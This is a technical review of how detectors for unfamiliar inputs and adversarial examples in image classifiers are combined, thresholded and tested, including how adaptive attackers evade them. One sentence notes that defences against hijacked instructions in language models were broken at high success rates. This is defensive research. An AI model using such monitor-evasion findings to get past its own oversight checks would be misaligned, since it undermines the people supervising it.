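The minimax ensemble did better on 19 of the 24 groups of attacks. NSS's score fell to 0.094 on one group, probably because that group included the Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. NSS scored above 0.95 on the groups with weaker and stronger changes that did not include this attack. This illustrates the danger of relying on one detector that misses a type of attack.

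NSS had trained on weaker attacks than the ensemble's members, which may explain part of the difference. A single network trained on all four objectives together would be a closer competitor to the ensemble. Granese and colleagues also added NSS to the ensemble as a fifth member and retested on attacks where NSS had won. The larger ensemble beat the original one every time and beat NSS alone in most cases. These 2023 results support combining detectors with different weaknesses, but they don't show that specialised training was necessary.

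Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, develop the same formula for a defender who has existing detectors but no data to train or test them. The rule is optimal in their minimax sense if at least one detector is effective against each attack. They report better and more consistent results than earlier detectors on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, even in settings that violate this assumption. The detectors again specialise in different attacks, so the experiments don't show whether the rule works for fog or new classes.

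They also derive a limit on how badly the ensemble can do against an attack that none of its members has seen:

error on the new attack ≤ error on known attacks + d + e

Here d measures the difference between the new attacked images and the known ones, and e measures how far the correct labels differ between the two situations. If the known error is 0.05, d is 0.1 and e is 0, the error on the new attack is at most 0.15. But d can be as large as 2. If d is 1.5 and the other values stay the same, the formula gives a limit of 1.55, which is no use because an error rate can never exceed 1.

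## Setting thresholds and limiting false alarms

Every combination rule uses at least one threshold. Engineers usually set it using only normal data. As *DSDE* (2024) describes, they choose the share of in-distribution inputs that should pass, such as 95%, and set the threshold at the score that lets that share through. This fixes the false-alarm rate on in-distribution data but ignores the scores of bad inputs. Engineers who have examples of a threat can look for a threshold that better separates those examples from normal inputs.

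### Tuning with and without the threat

Dang and colleagues measured how much such examples help. They built 24 monitors to reject wrong predictions, combining three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers), two network designs and four scores (softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and a box test). They tested each monitor on nine threats, one at a time: three collections of unfamiliar images, three changes in brightness, sharpness and pixel size, and three attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool).

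For each of the 216 pairs of monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images.

| Tuning data | What the engineers know |
|---|---|
| Normal images | Nothing about threats |
| Normal images and the target threat | Exactly which threat will occur |
| Normal images and the eight other threats | Many threats, but not the one that will occur |
| Normal images and all nine threats | The right threat, among many others |

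The tests always used held-out halves of both the normal images and the target threat's images. Tuning on normal images alone is possible because the networks misclassified 7% to 27% of them, which provided examples of errors.

Tuning also needs a measure of success. Dang and colleagues began with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are justified. In 116 of 864 runs this produced a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every test image. They blamed the unequal numbers of right and wrong predictions in the tuning sets and tried two remedies. One was to oversample the smaller group before computing F1. The other was a different measure:

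g-mean = √[detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

A monitor that rejects everything has a detection rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1, so its g-mean is 0.

Thresholds tuned with the target threat did best under both measures. Adding the eight other threats to the tuning set made the results worse. Once those eight were included, adding the target made no significant difference, because its images were too few to move the threshold. If all the collections were the same size, the target would supply about 6% of the tuning images.

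The evidence that adding unrelated threats does harm is weaker when engineers have no examples of the target than when they do. With g-mean, normal images alone did better than normal images with eight other threats, but with oversampled F1 they did worse. Dang and colleagues therefore compared the better version of each. Normal images tuned with g-mean gave higher g-mean scores on the test images, with no significant difference in F1. They recommend this combination when the threat is unknown.

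The effect on the scores is visible in one of their cases, which uses the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with FGSM as the target.

| Tuning data | Detection, F1 | False alarms, F1 | Detection, g-mean | False alarms, g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 97% | 45% | 91% | 32% |
| With the target threat | 91% | 32% | 88% | 29% |
| With eight other threats | 94% | 35% | 61% | 16% |

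Ordinary mistakes have scores close to those of correct predictions, so tuning on them alone gives a low threshold and many false alarms. In the mixed pool, the scores of errors and correct predictions overlap because some threats are barely perceptible and cause errors with low scores, while others make an image look very unusual without changing the network's correct answer, which produces correct predictions with high scores. Tuning for F1 then leads to a low threshold that catches the low-scoring errors, while tuning for g-mean leads to a high one that avoids flagging the high-scoring correct predictions. The high threshold missed 39% of the errors.

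Dang and colleagues picked this case because its tuning sets differed so much, but even here the known target helped little under g-mean (0.791, compared with 0.787 for normal images alone). Their statistical tests compare ranks, so they show that knowing the threat helps consistently, but not that it helps a lot.

They also compared tuned thresholds with the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions. The tuned thresholds had better F1 and g-mean scores, but the 95% rule raised fewer false alarms because it is set to reject only 5% of correct predictions. If a system can't tolerate a false-alarm rate of 29%, its designers have to set an acceptable rate first and accept the resulting detection rate.

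The study supports specialised thresholds only for threats that engineers have identified in advance, for example through a safety analysis. Even then, the experiment favours these thresholds, because each test contains only one threat and the monitor already has the threshold for it. A deployed system would need either a different score for each threat or another way to tell which threat is present, such as a rain sensor.

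No one seems to have replicated the threshold experiment. The closest later evidence is *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tuned the internal settings of five OOD detectors instead of their alarm thresholds. The ranking of the detectors could change with the choice of tuning images, and this choice mattered more for detectors with more settings. VRA, which has three settings, separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.72 after tuning on random noise and 0.86 after tuning on attacked images. KNN, which has one setting, scored 0.90 in both cases.

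Mondal and colleagues also propose a method that needs no examples of threats. They retrain the network many times (50 for CIFAR-10), each time leaving out some of its classes, and treat images of the missing classes as unfamiliar. The resulting detectors had average AUROCs at most 0.034 below those of detectors tuned on the benchmark's own unfamiliar images, and sometimes did better.

*Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea to detect unknown attacks on internet-connected devices. It withholds each known type of attack in turn, finds the threshold that best detects it as an unknown, and averages the results. Unlike pooling, averaging gives every type of attack the same influence, however many examples it has. Averaging works best when the separate thresholds are close together. If the best thresholds for two attacks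 are 0.3 and 0.7, the average of 0.5 suits neither.

### How false alarms add up

Once each monitor has its threshold, the false alarms of the whole system depend on how many monitors there are. Suppose K monitors each reject a share α of safe inputs, independently of one another. A safe input passes the OR rule only if it passes every monitor, so the total false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − α)^K

At 5% each, three monitors give 14.3%, four give 18.5% and ten give 40%.

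Correlation between monitors changes their combined false alarm rate but not their individual rates. If three monitors each reject 5% of safe inputs, the combined rate ranges from 5%, when they always reject the same inputs, to 15%, when they never reject the same one. Independent monitors have a combined rate of about 14%, which is close to the worst case, and positive correlation lowers it. But monitors whose false alarms coincide often use similar signals, so they are also likely to catch the same bad inputs.

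In the runway system that Dario and colleagues built, three monitors together rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. Independent monitors with the same individual rates (20%, 19% and 8%) would have rejected 40%, so correlation between the monitors barely reduced false alarms. One of the three applies its own OR rule, rejecting an image if any of four properties, such as brightness, is out of range, so the number of monitors in a diagram can understate the number of tests.

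The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate within a limit by dividing that limit among the monitors. With a 5% limit, each of three monitors gets about 1.67%. The probability that at least one monitor raises a false alarm cannot exceed the sum of their individual probabilities, so the correction works however the monitors' alarms are correlated. The shares can also be unequal, such as 3% for the fog monitor and 1% each for the attack and new-class monitors.

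The Bonferroni correction is only slightly too strict when the monitors are independent, since it allows each one a false-alarm rate of 1.67% instead of the exact 1.70%. When their false alarms coincide, it can be much too strict, leaving the total false-alarm rate far below the 5% limit. Engineers who have enough safe data can measure the total rate directly and relax the thresholds until it reaches the limit.

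### How many specialists the limit allows

When the total false-alarm rate is fixed, adding specialists makes each one's threshold stricter, and at some point they lose their advantage over a general monitor. To illustrate where this happens, suppose that every monitor's scores on safe inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a threat raises the mean of the relevant score without changing the standard deviation. Suppose also that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a specialist catches 90% of the cases of its own threat, while a general monitor catches 70% of the cases of every threat.

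A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at 1.645. To exceed it 90% of the time, the specialist's score must average 1.28 more than that, or 2.93, on its own threat. The general monitor's score averages 2.17. With K independent specialists and a total of 5%, each may reject 1 − 0.95^(1/K) of safe inputs. If z_K is the threshold that gives this rate, each specialist catches

Φ(2.93 − z_K)

of its own threat, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For three specialists, the individual rate is 1.70% and the threshold is 2.12, so the detection rate is Φ(0.81), or about 79%. These figures ignore the few bad inputs that another specialist rejects by accident.

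| Specialists | False-alarm rate of each | Share of its own threat each catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.53% | 83% |
| 3 | 1.70% | 79% |
| 4 | 1.27% | 76% |
| 6 | 0.85% | 71% |
| 7 | 0.73% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 64% |

Six specialists still beat the general monitor's 70%, but seven fall just short. Counting accidental alarms from the other specialists would bring seven to almost exactly 70%.

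The break-even point depends heavily on the general monitor's detection rate. The specialists would keep their advantage only up to two specialists if the general monitor caught 80% of each threat, but up to 13 if it caught 60%. A designer deciding whether four specialists are worthwhile therefore needs a good estimate of the best general monitor's performance.

The result also depends on generous assumptions about the specialists: they are all equally good, all the threats matter equally, and every bad input belongs to a threat that has its own specialist. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose some bad inputs come from a threat that nobody foresaw, and the general monitor still catches 70% of them while three specialists catch only the 5% that they reject by accident. The general monitor then does better overall once that threat accounts for more than roughly one bad input in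 eight.

If the specialists' false alarms coincide, each can keep a looser threshold, and in the extreme case any number of them could catch 90% of threats within the false-alarm limit. Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution, however. If a few safe images have extreme scores, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% may reduce detection much more than the table shows.

### Conformal p-values

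The example assumes that engineers know the distribution of scores on safe inputs. Conformal p-values provide a limit on false alarms without that knowledge. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure. Engineers set aside n safe inputs that played no part in building the monitor, known as the calibration set, and compute their scores. A new input with score s then gets the value

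p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is at most the chosen false-alarm rate α, so it would flag this image at α = 5%.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new image is safe and comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50. This holds for any score, although a poor score will catch few threats. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning the new safe input and the calibration inputs could swap places without changing any probabilities. If a monitor should reject only wrong predictions, its calibration set should consist of images that the network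 classified correctly.

The size of the calibration set limits how strict a monitor can be, because with n calibration images no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1). Ten monitors sharing a 5% limit under Bonferroni each need a p-value of 0.005 or less to raise an alarm. With 99 calibration images the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, so the system would never raise an alarm, and it needs at least 199 images to be able to do so.

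The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, so the actual rate for their set will differ somewhat. The standard deviation of that rate is about 0.7 percentage points with 999 calibration images and about 2.2 with 99.

### Testing several scores at once

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine conformal p-values from K scores under a stronger guarantee. Their method sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and raises an alarm if, for any position i in the list,

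p_(i) ≤ α × i / (K × C), where C = (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

The sum in C protects against any dependence between the scores, which is necessary because they come from the same image. The factor 1 + ε protects against an unlucky calibration set. Magesh and colleagues prove that if the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate for that particular set is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, where the engineers choose δ. A smaller ε makes the monitor more sensitive but requires more calibration images.

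Magesh and colleagues' method treats general and specialised monitors differently. With three scores, a false-alarm limit of 5% and, for simplicity, ε = 0, it raises an alarm if the lowest p-value is at most 0.009, the second-lowest is at most 0.018, or the highest is at most 0.027. The Bonferroni correction uses only the lowest p-value, which must be at most 0.017. If the p-values are 0.020, 0.022 and 0.025, Magesh and colleagues' method raises an alarm and Bonferroni doesn't. If they are 0.012, 0.4 and 0.7, only Bonferroni raises an alarm.

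Bonferroni is the better choice for specialised monitors because a threat normally sets off only one of them. In the break-even example, a specialist with a cut-off of 0.009 would catch its threat 71% of the time, compared with 79% under Bonferroni.

Magesh and colleagues tested their rule on general scores, combining Mahalanobis distances and GRAM scores from several layers with the energy score. They calibrated on 5,000 normal images. The table shows detection rates at a 10% false-alarm rate for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The vote rejects an image if at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds.

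| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis | GRAM | Energy | Vote | Magesh and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93% | 90% | 42% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet | 83% | 80% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| LSUN scenes | 84% | 82% | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| iSUN scenes | 83% | 81% | 95% | 82% | 96% |

The energy score was the best single score on three datasets but by far the worst on house numbers. The combination of scores did not perform that poorly on any dataset. On a ResNet, the fourth layer's scores were more useful for house numbers, while those of the second, third and fifth layers were more useful for scenes and objects.

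Part of the gain comes from using more layers. The single Mahalanobis score uses one layer, and combining Mahalanobis scores from four layers, with no other score added, raised the detection rate on ImageNet from 83% to 95%. Leaving GRAM out of the full combination would have improved the result slightly, from 97% to 98%. The tests covered only unfamiliar images, so they do not show how well the rule works on attacks, fog or ordinary mistakes. The false-alarm rate stayed below the theoretical limit in all four combinations of network and normal data, sometimes by a wide margin.

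A less cautious method is to treat the lowest p-value among the monitors as a new score and calibrate that score on a second set of safe images. The ranking argument then applies to the whole system, so the total false-alarm rate meets the limit on average, however correlated the monitors are, without Bonferroni or C. This suits specialists well because a strong warning from one monitor can trigger an alarm.

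### When normal data drift

The guarantees fail when safe inputs stop resembling the calibration set. In the break-even example, if autumn haze raised the average score of safe images by half a standard deviation, a general monitor's false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 13%. The combined rate of three specialists would rise from 5% to 8% if the haze affected only one of them, but to 15% if it affected all three. Specialists can therefore limit the increase in false alarms, provided that their scores don't all shift together.

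In the thickest artificial fog that Dario and colleagues tested, the network still handled 71% of images correctly. The monitor that checks image properties rejected 94% of those correctly handled images, compared with 19% in ordinary conditions. The last-layer monitor's rejection rate rose only from 8% to 13%. Dario and colleagues accept such rejections because these conditions are rare, but at an airport with frequent fog, the rejections would make the system useless for days at a time.

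Drift can also begin before deployment, when people collect the calibration data. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) considers a monitor for adversarial prompts to language models. If the reference prompts come from a selected group of users, ordinary prompts from everyone else may look unusual, and the guarantee no longer holds.

One remedy is to reweight the calibration set. If hazy images are now twice as common relative to clear ones, each hazy calibration image counts twice as much as a clear one. This restores the guarantee for a single test if the weights are right, but estimating them is difficult. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) points out that weighted p-values also lack a dependence property that the standard way of controlling false alarms across many inputs relies on, so engineers need a different selection procedure. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted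 p-values to check the correction during use. Extreme values are evidence that the weights are inaccurate or that the relation between inputs and correct labels has changed.

The other remedy is to recalibrate on live data, where nobody has confirmed which inputs are safe. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that add incoming images to their reference collections. A few wrong additions can make further wrong additions more likely. In the worst conditions tested, when out-of-distribution inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, AUROC was 0.163 lower for detectors without a safeguard than for the same detectors with frozen reference collections.

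The proposed correction sets the threshold on the live stream but allows for bad inputs in it. If at most 10% of the stream is bad and the limit on false alarms is 5% of safe inputs, the monitor may reject only the top 4.5% of all inputs. Even if all the rejected inputs were safe, they would make up no more than 5% of the safe inputs. But when 10% of inputs are bad, the monitor can catch at most 45% of them, though this cap doesn't matter when threats are rare.

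### Rare threats

The rarer bad inputs are, the larger the share of alarms that are false, even if the false-alarm rate stays exactly at its limit. If a share π of inputs is bad and the monitor has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate α, the share of its alarms that are justified is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)α]

If one input in 1,000 is bad, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% is right in fewer than 2% of its alarms. A stricter threshold raises this share, but the monitor then catches fewer bad inputs. For half of its alarms to be right, the specialist from the break-even example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%, and it would then catch only 31% of the bad inputs it is meant to detect.

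False alarms add up quickly at high frame rates. A camera that delivers 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate would reject 5,400 good frames an hour, probably in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would mean rejecting only frames with p-values below 0.00001, which would require more than 100,000 safe calibration images.

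Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, when a monitor screens many inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values and finds the largest k for which

p_(k) ≤ (k/m) × α

It then rejects the k inputs with the lowest p-values. Here α limits the share of alarms that are false, not the share of safe inputs that trigger alarms. In a demonstration on a public dataset of space-shuttle measurements, the detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false, against a limit of 20%.

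The calibration set again has to be large. In a batch of 1,000 images with a limit of 20%, a single image needs a p-value of 0.0002 or lower to trigger an alarm alone. With 999 calibration images the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure raises no alarm unless at least five images have that value. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can raise an alarm, which suits a queue of recordings awaiting human review better than live driving. There are versions for inputs that arrive one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative.

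How often a threat occurs also affects whether a specialist for it is worth adding. Even if its threat is rare, a specialist takes up part of the false-alarm limit because it can raise a false alarm on any safe input. In the break-even example, adding a third specialist lowers the detection rate for the first two threats from 83% to 79%. If the specialists share the limit equally, the third is worth adding only if its threat makes up more than about 5% of bad inputs, or if missing that threat does unusual harm. Giving the third specialist a smaller share reduces this minimum but also makes the specialist less sensitive to its threat.

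## Testing against an attacker who adapts

Fog doesn't change in response to a fog monitor, but an attacker can study a monitor and look for inputs that it accepts. An attacker who ignores the monitor only needs an altered image x′, close to the original x, that the classifier f gets wrong:

f(x′) ≠ Ω(x)

An adaptive attacker also needs the monitor's score to stay at or below its threshold:

f(x′) ≠ Ω(x) and s(x′) ≤ τ

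Suppose 1,000 slightly altered versions of a photograph fool the classifier, and the monitor rejects 990 of them. If an attacker ignores the monitor and finds one at random, the monitor catches the attack 99% of the time. An adaptive attacker searches for the ten that the monitor misses and needs to find only one. The 99% applies to the images that a particular method of attack tends to produce, and is weak evidence about whether an attacker can find others.

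An adaptive test can prove that a monitor has a weakness but not that it has none, because a failed attack may only mean that the testers did not search well enough. The detection rate in such a test is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the monitor would achieve against a more skilful attacker.

### Combinations of weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one, using three combinations on small images. The first, feature squeezing, reduces an image's colours and smooths it, then raises an alarm if the prediction changes too much. The second joined a general classifier with specialist classifiers, each responsible for a group of classes that attacks tended to confuse, and treated disagreement as a warning. The third combined three detectors from separate research groups, one examining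 the image, one the network's hidden values, and one how typical the network's final features were.

An adaptive attacker defeated all three combinations with small changes to the images. The failure of the three separate detectors is the most relevant to monitor ensembles, because the detectors used different signals and combining them still did not stop the attacker. The specialists' failure is weaker evidence about specialised monitors, because they specialised in groups of classes rather than kinds of attack.

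Later work has mostly reinforced the result. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. Language models show the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve defences against harmful or hijacked instructions, most of them with success rates above 90%. These results don't prove that every combination must fail, but good performance against attackers who ignore the monitor has been a poor predictor of performance against attackers who adapt to it.

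### Whether more detectors make attacks more expensive

Granese and colleagues are more hopeful in their 2024 paper on the minimax ensemble. They argue that redundancy among detectors would make adaptive attacks difficult, perhaps prohibitively so. An attacker would need access to every detector and would have to keep track of which ones are in use, since the defender can always add another. They leave exploring this idea to future work.

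Let A_k be the set of altered versions of an image that fool the classifier and pass monitor k. Under the OR rule, the attacker needs an image that belongs to every set A_1, …, A_K. Adding a monitor can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it. Attacks become harder if the overlap no longer contains any images, or if those it contains are very hard to find.

That is unlikely when the monitors all read the same information. The four detectors in the minimax ensemble read only the classifier's logits, so neither they nor a hundred more logit detectors could distinguish an altered truck image from a ship image with the same logits.

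Monitors that rarely make the same mistakes look more promising, but the usual measurements of this can be misleading. Suppose four monitors each miss half the attacks from someone who ignores them, and their misses are independent. One attack in 16 would pass all four, compared with one in two for a single monitor, so the attacker would need eight times as many attempts. But an adaptive attacker doesn't choose attempts at random and may find a single change that gets past all four monitors. Adding monitors reliably makes attacks harder only if evading one monitor makes it harder to evade another or to fool the classifier.

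Granese and colleagues report an adaptive test in an appendix. They attacked the classifier together with one detector at a time, then with all four detectors at once. The table gives the ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-10 at the attack setting they identify as the most damaging overall. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Maximum pixel change | Attacker ignores the detectors | Detectors attacked separately | Detectors attacked together |
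|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.920 | 0.443 | 0.379 |
| 0.125 | 0.889 | 0.486 | 0.385 |
| 0.3125 | 0.800 | 0.566 | 0.372 |
| 0.5 | 0.946 | 0.621 | 0.367 |

Attacking the detectors separately was enough to bring the ensemble close to chance in most rows, and attacking them together took it well below chance. The ensemble again had to catch every altered version of the same photograph, but that rule does not explain the fall, because it also applies to the first column of results.

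Granese and colleagues then retrained the detectors on adaptive attacks and repeated the test at a pixel change of 0.25. The four detectors had AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.36, and the ensemble reached 0.55. They reasonably take this as evidence that the ensemble does more than copy its best member. The ensemble is still of little practical use, because catching 95% of the attacks would mean rejecting 73% of the normal images.

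These experiments measured detection, not the attacker's time, number of attempts or amount of computing, so the claim about the attacker's effort remains untested. The detection results give it little support for detectors that share their logits. An ensemble that also reads pixels and hidden values might do better, though the three detectors He and colleagues combined already had that kind of variety.

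### Fooling out-of-distribution monitors

Attackers can also target monitors for unfamiliar objects. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested this on large vision transformers trained to classify CIFAR-100 images. The attack altered 128 unfamiliar images, taken from CIFAR-10, to look normal to the monitor. It changed no pixel value by more than 1/255, a single brightness level.

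For softmax confidence, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.27. For the Mahalanobis distance, it fell from 0.98 to 0.41. A monitor based on CLIP, which compared each image with the names of familiar and unfamiliar classes, fell from 0.95 to below 0.10. The most resistant score was the relative Mahalanobis distance:

relative distance = distance to the nearest class − distance to the training data as a whole

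It fell from 0.97 to 0.72. All of these monitors were excellent before the attack, so their accuracy on unaltered images did not predict how well they resisted it.

Fort also averaged the scores of two networks and aimed the attack at the average. These networks took lower-resolution images, so the figures for single monitors differ from those above.

| Score and images | First network | Second network | Average of both |
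|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, unaltered | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Mahalanobis, altered | 0.561 | 0.549 | 0.687 |
| Relative distance, unaltered | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| Relative distance, altered | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.786 |

Averaging helped in both cases, and Fort recommends it as an easy partial remedy, but the best combination still lost 0.19. (The paper's table gives a loss of about half that, which its own figures contradict.) The attack was simple and used a fixed number of steps, so a stronger one might have done more damage. Both detectors in the combination were general and applied the same formula to different networks, so the gain is not evidence for specialisation.

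Image resolution had a larger effect. The networks enlarge the CIFAR images before processing them. When the attacker could alter only the original 32 × 32 pixels, 144 times fewer than in the enlarged 384 × 384 version, the Mahalanobis distance kept an AUROC of 0.93. A limit of 1/255 therefore means little unless the testers also say which pixels the attacker controls, and designers of a system with a high-resolution camera can't rely on the 0.93 figure.

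These attacks can fall under more than one monitor in a specialised ensemble. An altered picture of an unknown object is both a novelty and an adversarial example. The alteration may cause the novelty monitor to accept it, and an attack monitor trained only on altered pictures of known classes may also miss it.

### Training the classifier and the monitor together

A different approach is to make the underlying network harder to manipulate. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, train a classifier on both normal images x and a collection of unfamiliar images u. Leaving out a helper term that limits the damage to ordinary accuracy, the training minimises

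error(x) + β·D(x) + η·[K(u) + β·D(u)]

D measures how much the worst small alteration found during training changes the network's output. K measures how far the output for an unfamiliar image is from giving every class equal probability. The weights β and η set the balance. The network learns to give confident outputs for normal images and nearly even ones for unfamiliar images, even when someone alters the images slightly. One score, which measures how evenly the output is spread across the classes, then serves as a general monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

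The tests distinguish between attacks that alter unfamiliar images so that the monitor accepts them and attacks that alter normal images so that it raises false alarms. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a maximum change of 8/255, averaged here over the six unfamiliar collections that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used.

| Method | No attack | Normal images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
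|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, no attacks in training | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM, trained on altered unfamiliar images | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| TRADES, trained on altered normal images | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ATD, a separate detector on robust features | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

ATOM shows the risk of preparing for only one kind of attack. It holds up moderately well when the attacker alters unfamiliar images but fails when the attacker alters normal ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy network with two-dimensional inputs, which resisted only the kind of attack it was trained on. The pattern is weaker on real images, where TRADES was trained only on normal images but resisted both kinds of attack to a similar extent.

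HALO's robustness seems to come more from the training than from the score. With seven different scores on HALO-trained networks, the average AUROC under both attacks stayed between 0.60 and 0.63. This is a reason to work on the classifier before adding monitors to it.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also checked whether their attack was strong enough. The AUROC hardly changed after 40 steps of the attack, and neither attacks prepared on another model nor attacks without access to the network's gradients did more damage. These checks make the figures more credible, but an AUROC of 0.618 is not far above chance, and HALO gives up some performance on unaltered images to reach it. When CIFAR-100 supplied the normal data, no method exceeded 0.50 under both attacks.

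### Testing a batch of inputs

The most encouraging evidence for combining signals comes from *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which compares a batch of recent input images with a reference set of clean images, using two statistics. The spread statistic measures whether the features of the batch vary more or less than those of clean images. The instability statistic measures whether the features of each image react unusually when the method adds random noise to it.

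The method combines the two values, T = (T_1, T_2), into

Tᵀ Σ⁻¹ T

where Σ records how the two statistics vary together on clean data. Suppose each statistic has a value of 2, in units of its normal variation. If they are uncorrelated, the result is 8. If their correlation is 0.8, it is only 4.4, because the second warning mostly repeats the first. To set the threshold, the method shuffles the batch and the reference images together many times and finds the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed.

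The table shows how often the test detected attacked CIFAR-10 images at a false-alarm rate of 5% and a maximum change of 4/255. Each adaptive attack targeted the statistic under test.

| Statistic | 10 images, attacker ignores it | 10 images, attacker adapts | 50 images, attacker ignores it | 50 images, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| Instability | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
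| Both combined | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Under adaptive attack, the instability statistic does better than the spread statistic, and combining them does much better than using either alone. Without the adaptive test, the spread statistic would look perfect and the instability statistic redundant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can hide the abnormal spread fairly easily but finds it harder to remove the instability and still fool the classifier. An ensemble needs this kind of conflict between the attacker's goals to make attacks more difficult.

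The result covers only batches in which every image was attacked. In a test with attackers who ignored the monitor, only 10 of the 50 images in each batch were attacked, and the combination detected 35% of the batches. The spread statistic alone detected 78%, so the combination is not always better than its best member. A harmless change in conditions can also set off the alarm. Like other alarms based on a group of inputs, this one can't stop a car from acting on one altered road sign.

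### Robust detection and robust classification

Designers often add an attack monitor because making the classifier itself robust is difficult. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that effective training methods tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary images considerably. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) shows that avoiding this difficulty with a monitor is harder than it may seem.

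Suppose a classifier and its monitor together accept a clean image x and label it correctly. Suppose also that they either reject or correctly label every altered image within a distance ε of x. From this system one can build a new classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Take an altered image x′ that lies within ε/2 of the unknown original x.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the monitor accepts. There must be at least one, because x itself is among them.
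3. Output the label of the accepted image. It lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label must be correct.

If the monitored system fails on 10% of images at a distance of 8/255, counting false alarms on clean images as failures, the new classifier fails on at most 10% at 4/255. The search would take far too long to be practical, but the result can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied this check to more than a dozen published detectors and found that, for most of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. Their tests were probably too weak, though an unnoticed breakthrough is also possible.

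The result does not rule out good attack monitors, because a robust but impractically slow classifier may exist. A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into a slow detector robust at ε. A designer therefore can't avoid the difficulty of robust classification by building a specialised attack monitor. Splitting the monitor into five specialists doesn't help either, since the argument depends only on the system's final decision to accept or reject.

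The argument does not cover attackers who want to cause false alarms, because it counts the rejection of an altered image as a success. It also does not apply directly to unknown objects or to batch tests such as USAD, because it assumes that each input has a correct label among the known classes and that the system judges inputs one at a time.

### What an ensemble has to show

In a convincing test, the attacker knows the classifier, all the monitors, their thresholds and the rule that combines them, and attacks the whole system at once. Keeping these details secret may slow down a real attacker, but a single leak can end that protection. The testers should also attack each monitor alone, and a single general monitor with the same total false-alarm rate as the combination, tailoring the attack to each target. Without these comparisons, they can't tell whether combining the monitors helped.

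The result that matters is how often the attacker gets the system to accept a wrong prediction. If an attack fools the classifier on 98% of images and the monitors reject 60% of those, the attacker succeeds on 39% of all images. Readers can't calculate this figure from an AUROC alone, or from a detection rate reported without how often the attack fooled the classifier.

Testers should measure attempts to cause false alarms separately, particularly under the OR rule. An attacker has to evade every monitor to get a bad input accepted, but needs to set off only one to get a good input rejected. Each extra monitor can therefore make the system harder to evade but easier to disable. If a car brakes at every alarm, causing false alarms may be just as dangerous as evading the monitors.

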